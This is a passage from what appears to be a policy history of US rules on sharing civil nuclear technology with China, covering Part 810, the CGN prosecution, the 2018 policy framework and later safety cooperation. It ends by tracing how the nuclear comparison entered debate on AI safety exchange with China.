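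The screening's drug test and psychological interview may help identify someone who would endanger the plant, but they reveal much less about whether a reliable, law-abiding engineer will return to China in five years and use what he or she learned at the plant. To guard against that, the rule relies mainly on the confidentiality agreement, which an American employer might find hard to enforce in a Chinese court.

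### Four requests

The boundaries are easier to see in particular cases. Suppose that four American companies want to help reactor operators or designers in China.

The first company wants to carry out a risk assessment at an operating power station. If the station is under IAEA safeguards, the company can use the fast track. It must describe the work, cite the standards the assessment will address and wait for written approval. Its engineers must not do redesign work. If the station is not under safeguards, the company should expect to need specific authorization for the same assessment.

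The second company receives a call from a Chinese plant where cooling has failed and a radioactive release seems likely. If the plant is under safeguards and the release would endanger people nearby, the company can call the Energy Department and ask to use the emergency clause. Officials would then have to decide whether someone else could deal with the accident. That question might matter for a Chinese reactor of French or Russian design, because its supplier probably knows it better. At an AP1000, the American designer would be the obvious source of help. If the plant is not under safeguards, the emergency clause does not apply, but the department could still send its own experts.

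The third company wants to advise Chinese engineers on the emergency cooling system of a reactor they are still designing. This needs specific authorization, even if the advice would make the reactor much safer, and a policy adopted in 2018 now affects how officials judge the request. Part 810 exempts published research, so a professor could publish an analysis of a new cooling system without authorization, but a consultant would need it to explain similar findings privately to the people designing the system.

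The fourth company offers an upgrade to an operating reactor that would detect faults sooner and raise the plant's output. The rule has no test for deciding which purpose matters more. Since the Department refused to include efficiency improvements in the definition of operational safety, the company should assume the complete upgrade needs specific authorization. Unless the same software does both jobs, it could try to split the work, perhaps by offering training in fault detection through the fast track and applying separately for the rest. The company could ask the Department for advice, but it might have to choose between removing the feature that made the upgrade worth buying and waiting for a full review.

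## 2015–2018: the CGN prosecution and the new export policy

On 25 November 2015, nine months after the Energy Department published the new Part 810 rule, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2016 became law. Section 3136 required the department to watch transfers to China and Russia more closely. Over the next three years, closer attention from the intelligence agencies and the prosecution of a Chinese state company helped persuade the Trump administration to deny China most new nuclear technology by default, with an exception for operational safety.

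### Section 3136

The U.S. Code's *Interagency review of applications for the transfer of United States civil nuclear technology* covers the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, except the United States, Britain and France. That leaves China and Russia, which the law does not name.

The law gives the Director of National Intelligence a say in each authorization for these countries. The director must also warn the Department and Congress within 30 days of finding credible intelligence that a country has diverted American civil nuclear technology to its military. Every five years, the Secretary and other agencies must decide which civil technologies most need protection from military use, including use in naval reactors. The 14 days' notice to Congress applies only to those technologies.

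At first the Secretary had to report the other authorizations to Congress afterwards, every 90 days, and disclose whether any agency had objected or asked for conditions. By 2023 this report was due only once a year, according to the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized dealings in special nuclear material* (2023). Another annual report must assess whether each country and each recipient is complying with the terms of its authorizations. In 2014 GAO had found that the Department did little of this checking.

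These duties made approval politically riskier, because a Secretary who overrode the Pentagon's objection now had to tell Congress. They did not change the legal test for an authorization, and the Pentagon still could not block one.

The intelligence agencies' new role had the larger effect. The Energy Department had usually asked for intelligence reviews before, but an American official told reporters in October 2018 that the law had led to "more resources devoted toward that end". In an email to the Congressional Research Service, the Department wrote that the extra information this produced and the case against China General Nuclear Power (CGN) had "raised the risk level for these transactions beyond what was evident in 2015". Officials described little of the new intelligence in public at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the danger had grown and how much the government had begun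 to look harder.

### What CGN bought

In April 2016 the Justice Department announced charges against CGN, a state-owned company and the largest nuclear power company in China. The other defendants were Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an American engineer who worked for CGN as a senior adviser, and Energy Technology International, a consulting firm that Ho ran from his home in Delaware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) accused them of conspiring since 1997 to obtain technical help from American experts without the Secretary of Energy's permission.

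Prosecutors alleged that CGN wanted to design and manufacture reactor components sooner and spend less on research. In October 2009 Ho told a contact that his clients wanted to "bypass the research stage and go directly to the final design" of a reactor's instruments and then manufacture them, and that budget was no issue.

Much of the work concerned fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that make up a reactor's core. Ho recruited four current or former employees of the same nuclear company in Pennsylvania. He asked one of them to help find more people, but added "do not openly announce this news" because he did not want to alert the company. Another engineer wrote that they needed to check for legal problems with a nuclear technology transfer to China. In September 2010 he and a colleague nevertheless spent nearly three weeks in China, after preparing presentations on the design of fuel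 rods and assemblies.

The help continued by email. In 2014, CGN's staff sent questions through Ho about how to test part of a fuel assembly, and he forwarded the engineers' answers. One engineer also helped CGN find errors in two computer programs that predict how fuel behaves. A CGN employee thanked the engineer for teaching him to prepare test data and find bugs, and wrote, "You are a real good teacher for me." CGN was paying consultants to pass on the kind of tacit knowledge that Ding and Hecker describe.

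An engineer from Colorado worked on CGN's in-core detectors, which measure the power in different parts of a running reactor. He sent CGN descriptions of the detector system made by an American company that employed him until 1987. In 2013 and 2014 he helped test three of CGN's own reactor programs. Ho's firm paid him $22,698.54 in January 2015 for consulting and travel.

The expert whose work came closest to safety was a specialist in probabilistic risk assessment. King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case* (2017) identifies him as Ching Ning Guey, a senior manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. In 2004, when he worked for a Florida utility, he provided information about how long its nuclear plants were out of service and spent five days advising CGN's Daya Bay power station. In November 2013 he returned to China with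 three Electric Power Research Institute reports on reactor materials, damage to power plant pipes and the reliability of fuel in new plants. Ho later sent him $15,555.20, partly for this trip, from what Ho called his company's "slush fund".

CGN also wanted to design a small modular reactor, which has a much lower output than an ordinary power reactor and can be built largely in a factory. In February 2012 Ho asked a contact to spread the word among current and retired colleagues without revealing that CGN meant to build such reactors.

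### Why the help needed a licence

The consultants needed specific authorization to advise CGN. Ho needed it too, even when he only recruited them and passed on their answers, because section 57b also bans indirect participation. The exemption for public information did not cover reports that the research institute restricted to its members. Guey had access to the ones he took to China because TVA was a member.

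Some of this help could have made Chinese reactors safer. An operator can use a method for predicting pipe damage to decide which pipes to replace, and a tested computer program gives more reliable warnings about a reactor core. Guey's advice to Daya Bay, a working plant, perhaps comes closest to operational safety help, although the indictment doesn't describe what he advised. But CGN was paying the same experts to help it design fuel and a new reactor. The fast track would not have covered those projects, and the defendants had no authorization for any of the work. According to King's College London, Ho's plea agreement stated that he had discussed the work with Energy Department officials and knew he needed permission.

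The indictment charged the defendants with helping China's nuclear industry without permission. It did not charge anyone with theft or allege that any of the knowledge had reached the Chinese military. American officials later described the case as theft, with the Energy Department calling it a conspiracy to "steal U.S. nuclear technology". Some of the experts probably did share information that belonged to their employers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*, which announced the indictment, noted that legal nuclear cooperation with China was frequent.

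### The plea and the sentence

Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to the conspiracy charge under the Atomic Energy Act. Prosecutors dropped a second charge, that he had conspired to act as an unregistered agent of the Chinese government. They also let him plead guilty without admitting that he had meant to injure the United States or give China an advantage. His lawyers argued that he wanted to make money and make Chinese nuclear energy cheaper. The original charge carried a possible life sentence, but after the plea the maximum was ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act*.

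On 31 August 2017 Chief Judge Tom Varlan sentenced Ho to two years in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the judge said the case was less serious than the offences involving weapons of mass destruction that the same law covers. Prosecutors responded to the defence's point about civilian energy by arguing that China could not be trusted to act responsibly, even if Ho had not been trying to help its weapons programme. CNN (2017) called the prosecution rare.

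Guey had pleaded guilty in 2015 and cooperated with investigators. By June 2019 CGN still had not responded to the indictment, and the American government had turned to export licences to put pressure on it.

### A year without decisions

In 2017 the National Security Council began a review of nuclear trade with China. The FBI and the agencies that already reviewed Part 810 applications took part. During the review, the government put essentially all applications for China on hold, including those for equipment and material. The hold lasted more than a year, according to Morgan Lewis, an American law firm. By the autumn of 2018, nearly 30 requests to transfer technology were waiting.

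This backlog is hard to see in the Department's annual statistics, which cover all countries together. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2018) and its successor, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019), give these figures for specific authorizations:

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | 27 | 28 |
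| Approved | 18 | 16 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 5 | 9 |
| Returned without action | 15 | 7 |
| Average time for those approved | 14 months | 8 months |

The Department attributed the faster approvals to better procedures and "other factors". It had removed duplicate reviews and begun doing most of its checks while the State Department sought foreign assurances, much as officials had done before about 2005. But the average includes only approved applications, and requests for China had been among the slowest, so leaving them on hold may also have lowered the average.

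Neither report lists any refusals. The Department returned some applications without action because foreign assurances had not arrived in time, some because it could not finish consulting other agencies, and others because the work needed no authorization. In the first two cases, the applicant did not get permission, but the Secretary did not have to decide that the transfer would harm the United States.

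Some technology continued to reach China during this time because the two governments had specifically authorized certain transfers and joint work under their 123 agreement, which is the other exception to the ban in section 57b. These transfers continued in fiscal 2017 without individual decisions under Part 810.

### The policy of 11 October 2018

The administration announced the results of its review on 11 October 2018, and they took effect immediately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* gives a starting point for each kind of request. For technology under Part 810, the starting points are:

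| Technology | Starting point | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing authorizations, or extensions of them, for technology transferred before 2018 | Approval | Does not cover small or advanced reactors |
| New technology for operational safety | Approval | Needs a technical analysis of its relevance and benefit to safety, and an assessment of the end user |
| New technology needed to sell a commercially available item | Approval | Must be required for the sale |
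| Anything related to small modular reactors cooled by ordinary water | Denial | |
| Advanced reactors that use another coolant | Denial | |
| Other new technology after 1 January 2018 | Denial | |
| Any transfer to CGN, its subsidiaries or related entities | Denial | Includes changes to existing authorizations |
| Source code, and certain engineering and manufacturing techniques | Refusal | Not a presumption |

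Every presumption of approval also depends on an end-user check that finds nothing damaging. When the recipient has no connection to CGN, officials judge the risk case by case. They consider whether the military might get the technology, how the export could harm American security and the economy, and who is involved. They weigh these risks against the economic and strategic benefits and can attach conditions.

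The first line of the table let American companies keep supporting technology that China already had. If a company has already explained how a system works, stopping it from correcting a manual protects little and could make the plant less safe. The third line is also practical, since a customer who buys an ordinary part may need instructions to install it. The ban on most other new technology was meant to keep China from getting the next generation of American designs.

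The policy for equipment was somewhat less strict. It presumed approval for parts for AP1000 and CAP1000 projects, and for major CAP1400 parts similar to those already widely available. It also presumed approval for equipment for some small and advanced reactors, provided the supplier transferred no technology beyond what the customer needed to install and operate it. This is not fully consistent with the first list, because Part 810 treats an operating manual as technology.

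Officials would presume denial for equipment "related to direct economic competition with the United States". Their examples were the Hualong One, a reactor that China sells abroad, and American components unique to the CAP1400. The government was openly protecting American companies as well as national security. The equipment list has no exception for safety, so officials would presume denial even for an American component that would make a Hualong One safer.

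The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* describes the presumptions for equipment and material as executive branch recommendations, which the commission evaluates independently. The commission must still refuse any export that the executive branch has judged inimical, so in practice its independence mostly means that it can refuse exports the executive branch supports.

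### The exception for operational safety

Two lines of the policy contradict each other if read literally, because one presumes approval for new safety technology and another presumes denial for new technology in general. The safety line has to be an exception to the general one. Any transfer that officials approved after the announcement would take place after 1 January 2018, when the general presumption of denial already applied, so the safety line would have no effect if the general one took precedence.

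The 2018 policy gives an advantage to a company that wants to help a Chinese plant prevent accidents. Part 810's list of factors leaves out reactor safety, but under the policy a company that can show a safety benefit has a stated reason to expect approval. The fast track requires a company to name the safety standards its help will address, whereas the policy requires an analysis of whether the technology would help. The framework doesn't specify who does this analysis or how large the benefit must be.

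The exception may also cover more plants than the fast track, which is limited to existing reactors under IAEA safeguards, because the policy has no such limit. Suppose a Chinese utility has a working reactor that is not under safeguards, and an American company wants to teach its staff a new way to detect leaks. The company needs specific authorization, which the presumption now makes more likely. It still has to go through the interagency review and wait for assurances from Beijing.

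The policy left the fast track in Part 810. However, the clause for existing foreign reactors requires the Department's written approval, so officials could apply the new tests before giving it. The framework does not settle whether the tests apply to these approvals.

The policy is clearer about source code, the program text that engineers can read and change. It rules out transfers of source code for any purpose, which Morgan Lewis noted was already the government's practice. A company can sell a working copy of a program without its source code. A Chinese safety regulator might want the code to check exactly how an American program calculates temperatures in an accident, but someone with the code could also adapt the program to a different reactor, perhaps one for a submarine.

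The refusal had a military rationale. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, said in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (2019) that the Chinese military was already using foreign civil nuclear software to design new reactors. He accused a state shipbuilder that supports the naval reactor programme of illegally repurposing Western programs, citing research that Chinese institutions had published. If he was right, source code was one of the most dangerous things an American company could share, even when a civilian customer wanted it for a safety calculation.

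Safety help for a small modular reactor is harder to classify, because the policy presumes approval for operational safety technology but denial for anything related to small water-cooled reactors, with no rule for which presumption takes precedence. Officials worried that China would use small reactors on disputed islands in the South China Sea or in floating power stations, and use what it learned to improve its submarines. Since this concern applies to the reactor type and not just to particular knowledge, they would probably apply the presumption of denial.

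### CGN's reactors

The bar on CGN covers "any transfer" to the company, its subsidiaries and related entities, with no stated exception for safety. The framework also applies its case-by-case test only to recipients outside CGN. The CGN bar is therefore most naturally read as overriding the safety exception. American engineers who could expect to teach a leak detection method at another company's plant would face a presumption of denial if they wanted to teach it at CGN's Daya Bay plant.

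The exception was least useful for CGN, even though CGN was China's largest nuclear operator and so had the most nuclear power to run safely. The bar also depended on who owned the site. The NRC applied it to the planned Lufeng power station because CGN owned the site, regardless of what an American supplier wanted to send there.

The bar was supposed to last only until the government was "satisfied with CGN engagement on its indictment", so CGN could in principle end it by dealing with the American courts. This gave Washington a way to press a company it could not easily bring to trial. But refusing safety help also increased the risk to people living near CGN's plants, who had no influence over whether the company answered the charges.

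The bar was a presumption, so US officials could still approve a request if the safety case was strong enough. The framework does not mention Part 810's emergency clause, so a CGN plant under safeguards might still have qualified for it, and the Energy Department could still send its own experts. But the policy did not settle in advance whether to use either option, so officials would have had to decide during an accident.

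### How officials could overturn a presumption

The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service that an export subject to a presumption of denial could be approved only if the United States could "develop and enforce measures sufficient to mitigate the inherent proliferation risk(s)". The department said officials would still analyse each export subject to a presumption of approval and refuse it if the risk was too great.

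Officials need to find only one serious risk to refuse a request that starts with a presumption of approval, but to approve one that starts with a presumption of denial, they must find a safeguard that works and that they can enforce in China. This may be possible for equipment, as with the AP1000's pumps, but is much harder for know-how. Even a very large safety benefit would not meet the Department's test by itself, because the test is only whether the risk can be controlled.

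The policy also covered existing authorizations, but officials said it would probably leave the "vast majority" unchanged. NRC licences remained in effect. A company already helping with the AP1000 could therefore continue, but a new applicant faced a presumption of denial unless its proposal fitted one of the exceptions.

### Ford's case for the policy

Ford set out the official reasoning at a dinner in Virginia in June 2019. He said that the Obama administration had expected the 2015 agreement to serve American security, but that it had not. His main reason was "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy under which the armed forces can use civilian technology. He said that Chinese law required nuclear companies to support the security services and that institutions often hid their researchers' military connections. To cooperate with China's nuclear industry was therefore, he said, "to some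 extent inescapably to cooperate with the PLA", the Chinese army.

This is a strong argument against sharing a reactor design, but it also raises a problem for the policy Ford was defending. If any Chinese company may have to pass on what it learns, checking the end user can't offer much protection, yet all the presumptions of approval depend on such a check. The policy makes more sense if officials thought the approved technology would do little harm even if the military got it. That is plausible for old reactor technology and many operating procedures but less clear for new safety technology, which may be why the policy also requires a technical analysis.

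Ford also gave commercial and political reasons. He said China used subsidies and stolen technology to take over the world reactor market, and that customers could become dependent on it for decades. In July 2018 he had said the "hard question" was how far the United States could take part in China's nuclear market without helping China displace American influence, according to WRAL's *U.S. Puts New Restrictions on Nuclear Technology Exports to China*. His claims about Chinese companies call for some caution, because he also wanted other governments to be more careful about buying Chinese reactors, and American companies stood to gain if they were.

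Some of those claims concerned safety. Ford said China's industry had grown faster than its regulators could handle, and compared their position with that of American regulators before Three Mile Island. He accused all three of the big state nuclear companies of cutting corners. In the one case he described in detail, a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation had turned down a recommended training programme that would have helped qualify the Hualong One.

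Ford used this as a reason for other countries to be wary. It could equally be a reason to offer China more help, since an accident there would be a disaster whoever had designed the reactor. But his example also shows that an American presumption of approval will not make a plant safer if the Chinese company refuses training because it takes too long or costs too much. When companies like CGN hire individual consultants to avoid working with the original supplier, they may get advice from people who do not know the whole design.

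### What industry objected to

Dan Lipman, vice president for suppliers at NEI, the industry's trade association, accepted that the government's concerns were legitimate but called the commercial impact "clearly significant" because the policy closed the world's largest nuclear market to several technologies. In *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China*, NEI expected little effect on the large reactors already approved. The first four AP1000s were connected to the grid by then, so their suppliers had less to lose than companies that hoped to sell China a new design.

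Morgan Lewis was more pessimistic. It predicted that the presumption of denial for advanced reactors would amount to a ban, and wrote that companies hoping for a way to make new exports were "mostly disappointed". The one consolation was that the government would start deciding applications again. The Energy Department and the NRC promised to meet applicants immediately to clear the backlog, and even a refusal lets a company stop waiting and look for another customer.

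Neither NEI's summary of the policy nor the law firm's mentioned the presumption in favour of operational safety. Both were meant mainly for companies that sell reactors, components and fuel, and safety advice was a small business by comparison. Companies had also seldom used the fast track in its first twenty years, so they had little reason to expect much trade from a similar exception.

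## 2019–2026: what happened to safety cooperation after the policy

The 2018 policy gave American companies a better chance of approval if they wanted to help Chinese plants run safely. Public records show that officials approved at least three requests for China in the following year and that partnerships on advanced reactors ended, but not whether any company benefited from the policy. Official cooperation on nuclear security also lapsed, even though most of it had probably never needed a licence.

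### Counting the authorizations

The Energy Department reports to Congress each year on the applications for specific authorization that it has handled for all countries. The U.S. Department of Energy report for fiscal 2019, which began ten days before the policy, and the U.S. Department of Energy report for fiscal 2020 give these figures:

| Fiscal year, ending 30 September | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
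| New applications | 36 | 30 |
| Approved | 24 | 15 |
| Denied | 4 | 4 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 15 | 10 |
| Returned without action | 5 | 1 |
| Average time for those approved | 9 months | 9 months |

At least three of the 2019 approvals were for China, from the backlog of nearly 30 requests the government had put on hold. The Department mentioned them only because they had raised its average processing time, which would otherwise have been six months. The two averages imply that the three cases took about 30 months each, or between 22 and 38 months allowing for rounding.

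The Department did not describe the technology in these cases or explain why it approved them. The approvals may have been for safety help, but the policy also presumed approval for two other kinds of request. It is also unclear what happened to the rest of the backlog. In fiscal 2019 the Department closed 34 applications from earlier years, so many of the held requests were probably no longer pending by then, some perhaps because the companies gave up.

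Neither the Department's two previous reports nor GAO's earlier audit had listed any denials, so eight in two years suggest that officials had become more willing to refuse a request than to leave it pending. The timing suggests that the China policy was the cause, but the reports do not name the countries involved.

In fiscal 2020 the pandemic delayed the intelligence reviews that every application for China or Russia needs, so even a request to teach a Chinese crew a safer procedure would have had to wait.

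It is even harder to tell how often companies used the fast track. Companies must report their activities under general authorizations. The Department reviewed more than 600 such reports in fiscal 2019 and 568 in fiscal 2020, but its published totals do not separate safety help from other activities, or China from other countries.

The safety exception was still in force in October 2021, when Katie Strangis, a senior policy adviser in the office that runs Part 810, listed it among the current presumptions in *Overview of 10 CFR Part 810 Program* (2021). She wrote in her slides that experts at the national laboratories review the technology in each application, so they probably also do the technical analysis that the safety exception requires.

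The same slides are misleading about the fast track. They list operational safety help as a generally authorized activity and add that companies can make generally authorized exports "without any advance approval". But the regulation requires written approval for operational safety help, so a company that relied on the slides could have broken the law.

As of May 2026, the U.S. Code still required a yearly report on authorizations for China and Russia to several congressional committees, including those for armed services, foreign affairs, energy and intelligence. The Department and these committees should therefore have the missing figures for China and be able to see how many authorizations were for safety, but the public cannot. Even the general report seems to have stopped appearing in public after the fiscal 2020 edition, NNSA's *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing* (2021), which the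 Department posted in June 2021.

### The notice to the laboratories

The Department sent the policy to its laboratories on the day it took effect. In *PF 2019-03 U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, two senior procurement officials, Bashista and Hamilton (2018), asked the managers who oversee laboratory contracts to give the framework and the press release to laboratory directors. The notice is numbered 2019 because it came out in fiscal 2019. Its distribution list included Los Alamos, Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, the four laboratories that Sandia had named as participants in the Center of Excellence.

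The notice described the policy as guidance for licensing exports and contained no instruction for laboratories to stop working with China. But the press release referred to preventing China's "illegal diversion" of American nuclear technology, and a laboratory director who read it could reasonably have concluded that the US government would not welcome new projects with China.

The best-documented losses were in advanced reactors. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, had agreed in 2015 to build its first reactor with China National Nuclear Corporation, and Pan writes that the 2018 restrictions ended this partnership and others like it. American laboratories had also worked with Chinese institutes on reactors cooled by molten salt and on testing materials in a Chinese experimental reactor. Because these projects concerned new reactor technology, the end of TerraPower's partnership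 shows that the presumption of denial had an effect, but it is not evidence of how officials treated requests to make existing plants safer.

### Tighter controls on parts, easier rules for Thailand

The United States also tightened its controls on hardware. In August 2023 the NRC suspended a general licence that had let companies export certain nuclear items for nuclear use in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Tightens China-Related Nuclear Export Controls* (2023). The text of Part 110 does not reflect this change and still leaves China eligible for some general licences.

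The Commerce Department imposed new licence requirements three days later. The NRC gave little explanation, but Commerce cited military-civil fusion and China's efforts to expand its military nuclear capability, according to Steptoe's *US Government Revises Export Controls Regarding Commercial Nuclear Commerce with China*.

The next restrictions were US retaliation in a trade war, after China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had suspended licences to sell parts and equipment to Chinese nuclear power plants (*US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China*, Oman Observer, 2025). A wide range of other companies lost sales in the same two weeks.

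The two governments then began to remove some of these restrictions. By early July the United States had lifted its restrictions on chip design software and ethane, but NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* reported that the status of nuclear suppliers was unclear. GE soon got permission to resume sending jet engines to China. Nuclear equipment remained blocked, affecting companies including Westinghouse and Emerson, according to Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China's COMAC*. It is still unclear whether Commerce later restored the nuclear licences.

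None of this coverage mentions an exception for parts a plant needs for safety. If there was none, a Chinese operator might have been unable to replace worn control equipment because of a dispute over magnets. An operator that depends on licensed American help therefore has to plan for losing it, even after complying with every condition.

Pan notes that China set up its export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical advice. The controls were meant to stop nuclear technology from spreading, but in the dispute China used the same system to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

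Meanwhile, the US made nuclear trade with some other countries easier. Thailand's 123 agreement with the US took effect on 9 July 2025, and on 13 April 2026 the Energy Secretary decided to make Thailand a generally authorized destination. The decision appeared in the Federal Register on 14 May. Companies could then withdraw most pending applications for Thailand, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List*.

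Thailand, which has no nuclear power station, joined the list ten months after its agreement took effect. China is still not on it, although its first agreement dates from 1985. The law firm explained that the list is only for countries about which the US has no other policy or security concerns. Having a large reactor fleet, and so more people whom an accident might harm, does not help a country get on the list.

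### The dialogue at the Center of Excellence

Official cooperation on nuclear security had also lapsed by 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, wrote that year that competition between the two countries had "derailed official engagement", but it did not say when. Simon Thorpe, a fellow there, said that when relations are bad, meeting can hurt officials politically, even if the subject is unrelated to the underlying dispute.

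On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI held a meeting at the Center of Excellence near Beijing with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center. It was part of a "Track II" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts, that had met several times since 2018. The Chinese side was more official than the American one, because the State Nuclear Security Technology Center is a government body.

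The participants discussed how AI could help detect intruders and track nuclear material, especially during transport. They also considered cyberattacks that use AI and the danger of staff relying too much on AI. They agreed that humans must stay involved in every decision made with AI at a nuclear facility, and that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security.

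They also discussed small modular reactors. They thought these reactors would need extra protection, which could cancel much of the expected saving from modular construction. Experts can compare rules for guarding these reactors without exchanging the designs that the 2018 policy restricts.

Both delegations wanted to strengthen the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which its members will review in 2027. They also said that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities. According to NTI, the delegations identified ways the two governments could cooperate.

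Both available accounts come from NTI, which helped organize the dialogue and wants it to continue. They describe agreement between experts, but neither reports a change at a nuclear site or a commitment by either government. The dialogue keeps some specialists in touch, and Ding's work on tacit knowledge suggests this could matter if the governments want to cooperate again. But Chinese specialists cannot learn as much in two days of talks as they once did in months at the NRC and the American laboratories.

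### Safety reviews through the IAEA

The IAEA continued to give China safety advice. In July 2025 an international team that included an American regulatory expert reviewed China's nuclear safety regulator. The team praised the regulator's use of AI tools in safety oversight and its regular meetings with senior people in the industry, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

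According to the IAEA, the team also said that China's regulator should clarify how it would protect people in an emergency, document how it plans inspections, and set up a full programme to oversee safety culture at nuclear companies. An expert can give such advice by comparing a regulator's practice with published IAEA standards, so the advice need not reveal reactor designs.

Another IAEA team spent 17 days at San'ao, CGN's new power station on China's east coast. The Chinese government had asked the IAEA to assess the plant's safety before commercial operation, which CGN planned to begin in 2026. The IAEA conducts this kind of mission before a plant first loads fuel.

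An American company would have had great difficulty giving San'ao the kind of advice the IAEA gave, because the plant was not yet operating and belonged to CGN. But the IAEA checks a plant against general standards, whereas an American supplier could explain the faults of particular equipment.

### Pressure from other operators

Companies that run reactors also advise one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Members review one another's plants and exchange reports on incidents, and Chinese operators take part in both. Members have a strong reason to help the weakest among them, because an accident at one plant damages the reputation of all the others.

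Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the study of warhead locks, has also investigated why China has a good safety record in nuclear power and civil aviation. He told Schmidt Sciences, an American research funder, that much of the important cooperation took place through international industry associations rather than between governments. He thought "private naming and shaming" worked better than public criticism in the industries he had studied.

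The process depends on confidentiality. A badly run plant may share its safety data with other operators if they will not publish it. Those operators can then compare its performance with their own and press its managers to improve. If journalists and campaigners could see the data, the managers might withhold it.

Confidentiality also makes the results hard to verify, as Ding acknowledged. He described his conclusions as initial, and China's record could have other causes, such as its newer reactors, its own regulator or US training in the 1980s. But WANO's continued work gives Chinese operators a source of safety advice that does not depend on US-China relations.

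Countries also do not have to copy one another's methods to reach the same standard. American aviation encourages people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. Chinese aviation workers feared they would be punished for reporting. Ding's early interviews suggested that China dealt with this by punishing people more heavily for failing to report, and reached a similarly strict standard.

US participants in these exchanges can still face a licensing problem, because Part 810's exemption for public information does not cover reports that operators share in confidence. Chinese operators can get similar information from French, Japanese or South Korean members without involving the Energy Department.

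### Why cooperation shrank

Licensing law explains part of the decline. It stopped work on advanced reactors, and the long wait for an authorization could have discouraged companies from offering safety advice. But it cannot explain why official security projects ended, because the Energy Department did not need a licence to run them. It also does little to explain the lack of visible fast-track cases after 2018, since companies had seldom used the fast track before then.

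Political rivalry fits the official lapse much better. It also explains the suspension of licences in 2025, when Washington used nuclear parts as leverage in a trade war. But rivalry and licensing are not fully separate causes. Pan sees the 2018 policy as partly a result of the wider rivalry, and officials applying it decide how much risk to accept.

China also needs less American help than it used to. A researcher affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the *South China Morning Post* in June 2025 that China had replaced many imported nuclear parts, so American nuclear restrictions lacked the "real teeth" of those on chips (American Nuclear Society, *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China*, 2025). The rotating chairman of a Chinese nuclear industry association expects the country's nuclear capacity to reach 200 million kilowatts by 2040 (China Services Info, *China's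 nuclear power capacity ranks 1st globally*, April 2026). Both had reason to stress China's independence, but the country's success in building reactors supports their claims.

A country that can make its own pumps can still learn from another country's accidents. The IAEA found weaknesses in China's regulation in 2025, and even experienced operators compare their practices through WANO. The United States could also learn from China, which now runs more AP1000s than any other country. China's growing ability is therefore a good reason to offer fewer training courses and sell less equipment, but not to stop exchanging information about incidents.

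The Energy Department's unpublished records could help separate these causes. If American companies made many safety requests after 2018 and officials refused them or left them pending, licensing was a serious obstacle. If there were almost no requests, either Chinese plants did not want the help or companies did not apply because they expected their requests to fail. Telling these two apart would require interviews with suppliers and Chinese operators.

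Pan argues for a cautious revival of civil nuclear cooperation, perhaps starting with technologies that are not yet commercial and have limited military use. Companies would have fewer trade secrets to protect at that stage. His proposal conflicts with the 2018 policy, which is strictest about new technology. Lessons from incidents at existing plants would be easier to share under that policy, but sharing them would do less to restore the research partnerships Pan values.

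## 2020–2026: AI safety exchange reaches the same question

While official nuclear cooperation with China was shrinking, some American AI specialists began to cite its history. In 2020 Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The name refers to the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, which the United States described to the Soviet Union but refused to share with China. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments have not explained what American companies may tell Chinese developers directly.

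### How the nuclear comparison entered AI policy

The comparison rests on the assumption that the United States should want even a rival's AI systems to be under reliable control, because their failures could also harm Americans. AI safety information is knowledge that helps prevent AI accidents, misuse and loss of control. It could help keep AI systems under control, as the locks did with warheads.

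Matheny also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its final report, in March 2021, was mainly about winning a technological competition with China. The report recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands presume denial for exports of advanced chip-making equipment to China, much as the 2018 nuclear policy did for new reactor designs. But it also recommended talks with China and Russia about how AI could make a military crisis more dangerous, and called for both countries to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

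In the same month, *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) reviewed the US government's existing tools for shaping AI research and its use, including export controls. Matheny and Jeffrey Ding both commented on the paper. Ding's 2024 study of the warhead locks is a warning for AI policy, because governments that wait for a crisis before introducing their specialists to each other may be able to exchange only simple messages.

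RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compared AI safety engagement with the Cold War conversations about locks. The commentary argued that the safety of Chinese AI matters to the United States because China develops some of the most advanced systems. It also cited the strategy of the then-new US AI Safety Institute, which aimed for as many countries as possible to adopt good safety practices.

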